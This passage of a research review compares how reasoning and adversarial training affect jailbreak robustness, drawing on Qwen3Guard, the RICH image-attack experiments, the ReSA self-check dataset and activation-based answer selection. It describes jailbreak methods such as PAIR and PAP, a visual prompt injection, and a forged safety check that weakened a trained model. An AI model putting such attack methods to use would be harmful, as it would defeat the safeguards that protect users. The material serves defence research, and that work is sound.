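The team measured safety with two judges, a large Qwen model and an outside classifier, WildGuard. Neither judge had supplied the reward. All figures are percentages.

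| Reasoning | Training | Safe, Qwen judge | Safe, WildGuard | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Off | With safety and helpfulness reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |
| On | Original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| On | With safety and helpfulness reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

Training on attack data raised safety by 39.6 percentage points with reasoning on and 39.0 with it off, by the Qwen judge's scores, so there is little sign that the two strengthened each other. Turning reasoning on slightly lowered safety both before and after training, though if the judges also read the reasoning, they may have had more to flag.

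These results come from one small model, tested with reasoning on or off but not with different lengths of reasoning. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so they don't show how the model would handle a new attacker. Some of the gain may come from the plain harmful requests in the training data rather than the jailbreaks. The training also lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 55.9% to 51.2% with reasoning on.

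The report presents this work as one use for Qwen3Guard, so it isn't evidence that the team trained its main models on jailbreaks.

### Why developers publish filters for open models

The Qwen team released a safety classifier because it expects some people who run its models to need one, and OpenAI similarly released gpt-oss-safeguard. These releases are some evidence that reasoning has not made classifiers unnecessary. But a separate classifier also lets deployers enforce their own rules, and the Qwen team found its classifier useful for training. Meta published the first LlamaGuard in 2023, before OpenAI's first reasoning models, so releasing a companion classifier is also partly an older habit.

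A published safety classifier has no effect unless whoever runs the model installs it. An honest business may do so to protect its customers, but someone who downloads a model to get harmful help has no reason to. The developer's remaining defences against that person are omitting material from the training data and training the model to refuse, though further training may remove the refusals.

The accounts from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen don't show how other open-weight developers, including those behind Kimi, GLM and Mistral's models, prepare them for attacks. The gpt-oss card adds only a little evidence about Kimi K2, which is that OpenAI used jailbreaks to get past its refusals, as it did with R1 and a Qwen 3 reasoning model, when comparing the models' knowledge of biology.

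## Experiments that vary reasoning and attack data separately

The Qwen team's experiment on its 4B model varied reasoning and training on harmful prompts separately. Most accounts of developers' practice do not include such a comparison. These comparisons can show what a model needs if researchers keep everything else as constant as possible.

Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be a low and a high amount of inference-time compute, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ stand for training without and with attack data. If $R$ is robustness, the two strengthen each other when this quantity is positive:

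$$I=\big[R(c_1,a_1)-R(c_0,a_1)\big]-\big[R(c_1,a_0)-R(c_0,a_0)\big]$$

The first bracket measures what extra computation adds to a model trained on attacks, and the second measures what it adds to a model that wasn't. If $I$ is negative, the benefits of reasoning and attack data partly overlap. For the Qwen model, $I$ was only 0.6 percentage points by the Qwen judge's scores. The sign of $I$ doesn't establish whether reasoning can replace attack data.

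### Reasoning about an image the model has misread

McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps more when the training data resembles the parts of the attacked input. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It relies on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has learned to follow instructions about photographs and to recognise images despite adversarial noise may be able to follow an instruction about a noisy photograph. More computation can then help the model apply such instructions, including safety rules.

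A model that misperceives an image reasons about the wrong thing. McDonald and colleagues gave several models a distorted photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA, a small open model that reads images, described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. The researchers gave this description and a list of categories to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. A related model that had been adversarially trained described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird after brief reasoning and the right one after longer reasoning.

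If RICH is correct, training on attacks complements reasoning because it familiarizes the model with the parts of an attack, so each additional unit of reasoning helps more.

To test this, the researchers compared three LLaVA-style models. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA's image encoder (the part that turns pixels into numbers the language model can use) had received light adversarial fine-tuning, with each pixel changed by at most 2 steps on a 255-step scale. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training throughout, with changes of up to 8 steps. On four standard image tasks under attack, the original averaged 1.0, FARE-LLaVA 20.1 and Delta2-LLaVA 61.5.

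In the main experiment, the model had to name the shape of an object, such as a football, and the attacker wanted the answer "cube". The attacker had access to the model's internals and adjusted the image's pixels up to 100 times, each time making the wrong answer more likely. The prompt might include a rule that text takes priority over the image, followed by a sentence describing the ball as round. McDonald and colleagues increased the computation by repeating that sentence. They measured the average number of adjustments the attacker needed across twelve combinations of image and question.

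| Model | Pixel limit | No rule | Rule, sentence once | Rule, sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

At the higher pixel limit, the rule and its repetitions added 37.8 steps for Delta2-LLaVA and 1.2 for LLaVA, so $I$ is 36.6. FARE-LLaVA gained little at that limit but more at the lower one, where the attack was closer to what its encoder had trained on. That is what RICH predicts. (At the lower limit, Delta2-LLaVA withstood all 100 adjustments.)

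However, this is a strange kind of inference-time compute, because the repeated sentence contains the correct answer and the model doesn't reason about anything. The experiment measures how well a model can hold on to a rule under attack, which matters for deliberation but isn't the same thing. At the higher limit, the attacker also beat Delta2-LLaVA partly by making the ball look like a real cube, which changed what the picture showed, so the attack was no longer purely a disguise.

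A test with a visual prompt injection has a similar limitation. An image contained a written insult, and the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the image. When the researchers had already written an acceptable opening for the model's reply, this instruction made the attack harder against Delta2-LLaVA and easier against LLaVA. Without that opening, it had little effect on any of the three models.

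### Adding real reasoning to the image tests

McDonald and colleagues also had the models reason in words before classifying 200 distorted images. Attackers had made these images to fool other models and had no access to the models in this test. The figures are the percentages of images classified correctly.

| Model | Adversarial training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 38.0 | 44.5 |
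| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0 | 18.0 |

Only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly at the researchers' strict 1% level, though LLaVA's gain would have passed at the common 5% level. On 200 images, reasoning gave LLaVA 13 more correct answers and Delta2-LLaVA 22 more. That nine-image difference is consistent with RICH's prediction but too small to establish that reasoning and adversarial training strengthen each other. The two large models had to choose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores aren't comparable with the others, but their small gains suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

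The cleanest comparison uses a single reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, which combines an image encoder with gpt-oss-20b. The researchers forced the model to reason for a set number of tokens, with and without light adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made the model significantly more robust only after the fine-tuning. On a distorted picture of a weevil, the fine-tuned version's reasoning mentioned the insect's long snout 28 times. The original version's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and described it as absent, and its answer was wrong.

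One result in the appendix complicates this. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of the encoder with different pixel limits. Some versions became very robust in training but less accurate on ordinary images, and these gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the gains that reasoning could have. If so, a little training on attacks makes reasoning more useful, so $I$ is positive, but a lot leaves less for reasoning to add, so $I$ may shrink or turn negative.

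RICH also doesn't require the familiar components to come from attacks, which fits OpenAI's finding that a model could refuse encoded requests without any encoded safety data. A language model usually understands a jailbreak's words even when it misjudges their purpose, whereas LLaVA couldn't recognise the bird. The case for training on attacks is therefore strongest when the attack is unlike anything in ordinary data, such as adversarial pixels, and weaker when the attacker writes plain sentences.

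In the abstract of the final version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, McDonald and colleagues advise developers to combine defences added during training with defences applied at inference. They don't recommend adversarial training for every model, because it can lower performance on ordinary inputs.

### Safety reasoning without jailbreaks in the data

For text, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing reasoning without attack data. The paper compares how well a model follows safety principles when it learns from detailed written rules and when it learns from a short rule with illustrative cases. For example, if a teacher asks for code to attack a practice website in a class exercise, a rule against cyberattacks suggests refusing, but a case about a similar exercise might show why helping is acceptable.

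The researchers trained two small models on 500 requests from a public dataset. They describe the requests only as harmful and mention no jailbreaks. The models were LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which reasons before answering only if asked to, and Deepthought-8B, which does so by default. The researchers then tested both models with two kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting a request based on the replies it gets. In PAP, a model rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal that misrepresents its purpose. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

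| Training on the 500 requests | LLaMA, PAIR | LLaMA, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Plain refusals, no reasoning | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with cases | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

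The first four rows use the same requests but vary the responses the model is trained to write. In the last row, the model generates its own reasoning and receives a reward of 1 for a refusal with reasoning, 0 for a refusal without reasoning, and −1 for complying.

The LLaMA results suggest that deliberation can help a model resist attacks even without attack data. Reinforcement learning on 500 apparently plain requests more than halved the success rate of both attacks. It also raised the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered from 88.0% to 89.1%. However, the original model had already had Meta's safety training, which may have included jailbreaks.

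The results are less encouraging for Deepthought, the only reasoning model of the two. Reasoning data of any kind barely improved its resistance to PAIR, and plain refusals protected it much better against both attacks. Jin and colleagues report that training on plain refusals made the models refuse many harmless requests, so this method wouldn't produce a usable product. These results suggest that, in this experiment, safety reasoning mainly helped the model tell harmless requests from harmful ones, rather than making it harder to trick.

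Jin and colleagues also tested putting the rules or cases in the prompt, without the training. This worked surprisingly well for Deepthought. With cases in the prompt, PAIR's success rate fell from 84.0% to 48.4% and PAP's from 48.7% to 19.8%, both lower than after any of the training on reasoning. For LLaMA-3-8B, however, the same prompt raised PAIR's success rate from 44.4% to 72.2%. The detailed rules did worse than the cases on both models, and LLaMA-3-70B also became easier to break with PAIR.

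Apparently, only a model trained to reason could use the material in its prompt to judge the request. Jin and colleagues think the long rules led models to concentrate on the listed dangers and overlook others. The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on safe requests. Even in the best case, PAIR succeeded against Deepthought almost half the time, so the prompt material was far from an adequate replacement for other preparation.

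### What a wider range of jailbreaks adds

Researchers at ByteDance and Hong Kong Baptist University trained the self-checking model in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* on a dataset called ReSA. In each example, the model summarises the answer it would naturally give, checks the summary against a safety policy, and then answers or refuses. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The rationale, as with an output classifier, is that a purpose the request can hide is usually clear from the answer.

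The ReSA training set has 80,426 examples. About 64% are jailbreak-style prompts, and more than half of those are harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, which teach the model not to refuse on style alone. ReSA therefore combines adversarial training with training in safety reasoning.

One group of experiments partly separates the effects of reasoning and attack data. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, the public collection that the Qwen team also used, with ordinary responses and no reasoning. They trained a second copy on the WildJailbreak part of ReSA, with the self-check. They trained a third on all of ReSA, which adds nearly 17,000 prompts made with PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, a method that mutates jailbreak templates. No training data came from ReNeLLM or TAP, two other automated methods. The figures are percentages of responses that LlamaGuard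 judged safe, and the average covers eight tests, including plain requests.

| Training | PAIR | PAP | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | TAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 38.7 | 19.2 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 31.3 |
| WildJailbreak, no reasoning | 27.8 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 55.0 | 40.6 | 64.9 |
| WildJailbreak, with self-check | 45.7 | 74.8 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| All of ReSA, with self-check | 71.9 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 89.5 |

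Adding the self-check raised the average by about 11 percentage points, although the version with it had only about a quarter as many examples. Adding more kinds of attack raised the average by another 14 points and improved results by about 11 points against each of the two methods that supplied no training data. One of these, TAP, searches for successful rewordings much as PAIR does, so it wasn't entirely unfamiliar. But the result still supports the idea that training on varied attacks gives some protection against new ones, as OpenAI later found with Astra's held-out attackers.

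The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the WildJailbreak responses, while other models wrote ReSA's, and the full set is larger and more varied. LlamaGuard also helped select ReSA's training data, though two other judges ranked the four versions in the same order by average score. Most importantly for the claim about reasoning, the researchers didn't train a version on plain requests alone, so the table doesn't show how well the self-check would work with no jailbreaks in the data.

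Another comparison kept all the prompts, including the attack data, and changed the style of reasoning. The researchers built their own version of deliberative alignment, in which the model checks the request instead of a draft answer. This version averaged 90.0% on two attacks, compared with 93.3% for the self-check, so the choice between these two styles made only a small difference.

### Five hundred examples, most of them jailbreaks

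The researchers report that training on 500 examples can give results comparable to training on the full set of 80,426. The average share of safe responses on four tests was 49% for the original Qwen model, 88% after training on 100 examples, 89% after training on 500 and 94% after training on the full set.

This sounds like evidence that a model needs very little attack data, perhaps because it already knows how to reason and only needs to learn when. But the researchers drew the 500 examples at random from the full set. A random sample of that size should contain about 322 jailbreak-style prompts, of which about 142 are harmful:

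$$500\times\frac{22{,}763}{80{,}426}\approx 142$$

So the result supports using less attack data, not removing it. The four tests were also the easier ones. They included plain requests and jailbreaks the researchers had written for another model, but not PAIR or TAP, which adapt to the model they attack. Even so, the failure rate on the four tests was nearly twice as high with 500 examples as with the full set.

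### Prompting a stronger model instead

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* also concludes that inference-time strategies alone are not enough. The researchers prompted existing models to put safety first or to reflect on safety before answering, then tested them with PAP and with PAIR jailbreaks written against GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses 76.0% of the time and o4-mini 80.2%, compared with 93.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ReSA.

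The prompts did help GPT-4.1, which improved from 43.0% to 78.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, which improved from 35.3% to 80.0%. But DeepSeek-V3 then answered 81% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 95%. The researchers argue that a reasoning model can't check its answers reliably if it hasn't learned the safety policy well.

That may be right, but the comparison gives the trained model a large advantage, because ReSA contains thousands of examples of both PAIR and PAP. The version of Qwen trained only on the WildJailbreak part of ReSA averaged 72.0% on the same two tests, lower than R1 or o4-mini with a prompt. Adding the PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer examples raised its average to 89.6%. Much of the gap between training and prompting therefore seems to come from training on examples of these attacks, not from learning the policy. R1 and o4-mini had also had their own safety training, so their results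 don't show how well reasoning works without it.

The self-check also gives attackers a new target. When the researchers added a forged safety check to the end of the jailbreaks, the trained Llama model's average on four tests fell from 96.3% to 92.7%, and its score on the PAIR jailbreaks fell from 89.8% to 78.3%. The researchers suggest rejecting any prompt that contains the markers used in the check, which would filter one particular form of attack.

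### When more computation does nothing or does harm

A model can also use inference-time compute by answering several times and keeping the best answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, an April 2026 study from the University of Maryland, tested this on small models that had learned safety reasoning from larger ones. The researchers combined seven teacher models with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger teachers didn't consistently produce safer students.

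The students were also inconsistent. When a student gave harmful help once, the researchers often found that more than half of its eight answers to the same request were safe. They suspected that the harmful answers came from habits the student had before it learned to reason about safety. To find the safest of the eight, they compared the student's activations at the end of each answer with those of the original model:

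$$r^*=\arg\min_{r_i}\;\frac{h_{\text{trained}}(r_i)\cdot h_{\text{base}}(r_i)}{\|h_{\text{trained}}(r_i)\|\,\|h_{\text{base}}(r_i)\|}$$

Here $h_{\text{trained}}$ and $h_{\text{base}}$ are the activations in the same layer of the two models, and the fraction measures their similarity. Choosing the answer least like the original model's behaviour reduced attack success by about 28%, 31% and 35% on three sets of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by roughly 8% and 11%.

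This gain in robustness came from computation at the time of the request, without new attack data, but it depended entirely on how the researchers chose among the answers. Choosing at random made almost no difference. Choosing the answer the model was most certain of, a method that works well in mathematics, raised attack success by 46%, 76% and 87%. These models tended to be more confident in harmful answers, so using more computation this way made them less safe.

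The researchers also attacked two of the students with PAIR, which adapts its attack over several turns. Safety reasoning reduced PAIR's success rate from 88% to 68% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 68% to 18% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. Using extra computation to choose among eight answers lowered the Llama model's rate only to 66% and left the Qwen model's at 18%. Because the study didn't vary the share of jailbreaks in the training prompts, it can't show whether the training would have worked as well without them.

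McDonald and colleagues point out that their main experiment avoids the harm Wu and colleagues found from exposed reasoning, because they lengthened the prompt instead of the reasoning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason at length in view of an attacker.

### From small open models to frontier models

Researchers use small open models for these experiments because they can retrain them and remove data, which outsiders can't do with a hosted model. Some of the results probably depend on the models being small. LLaMA-3-8B became easier to jailbreak when given safety rules to reason about, but a frontier model follows long instructions much more reliably and is unlikely to react the same way. The Maryland researchers trained only a small set of added weights in each student model, so it isn't surprising that old behaviors persisted. A developer that applies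 far more reinforcement learning to its own model may remove more of them.

The attackers were weak too. Most of the jailbreaks came from published methods run with open models or older commercial ones, and 500 examples might be much less effective against something like GPT-Red. Nobody knows whether these results from small models would hold if both the models and the attackers were stronger.

Results with a likely mechanism apply to other models better than exact percentages do. RICH has some support from a larger model, since the version of o1 that reads images showed the same difficulty in OpenAI's tests. Distorted images fooled it 46% of the time with little reasoning and still 39% of the time at the highest level shown. The benefit of varied attack data against text jailbreaks appears in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and, less directly, in Astra. The evidence that safety reasoning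 can work without jailbreaks in the data comes from smaller models and from OpenAI's test on a reduced version of o1-mini. Most of the attacks were far weaker than the ones developers now build.
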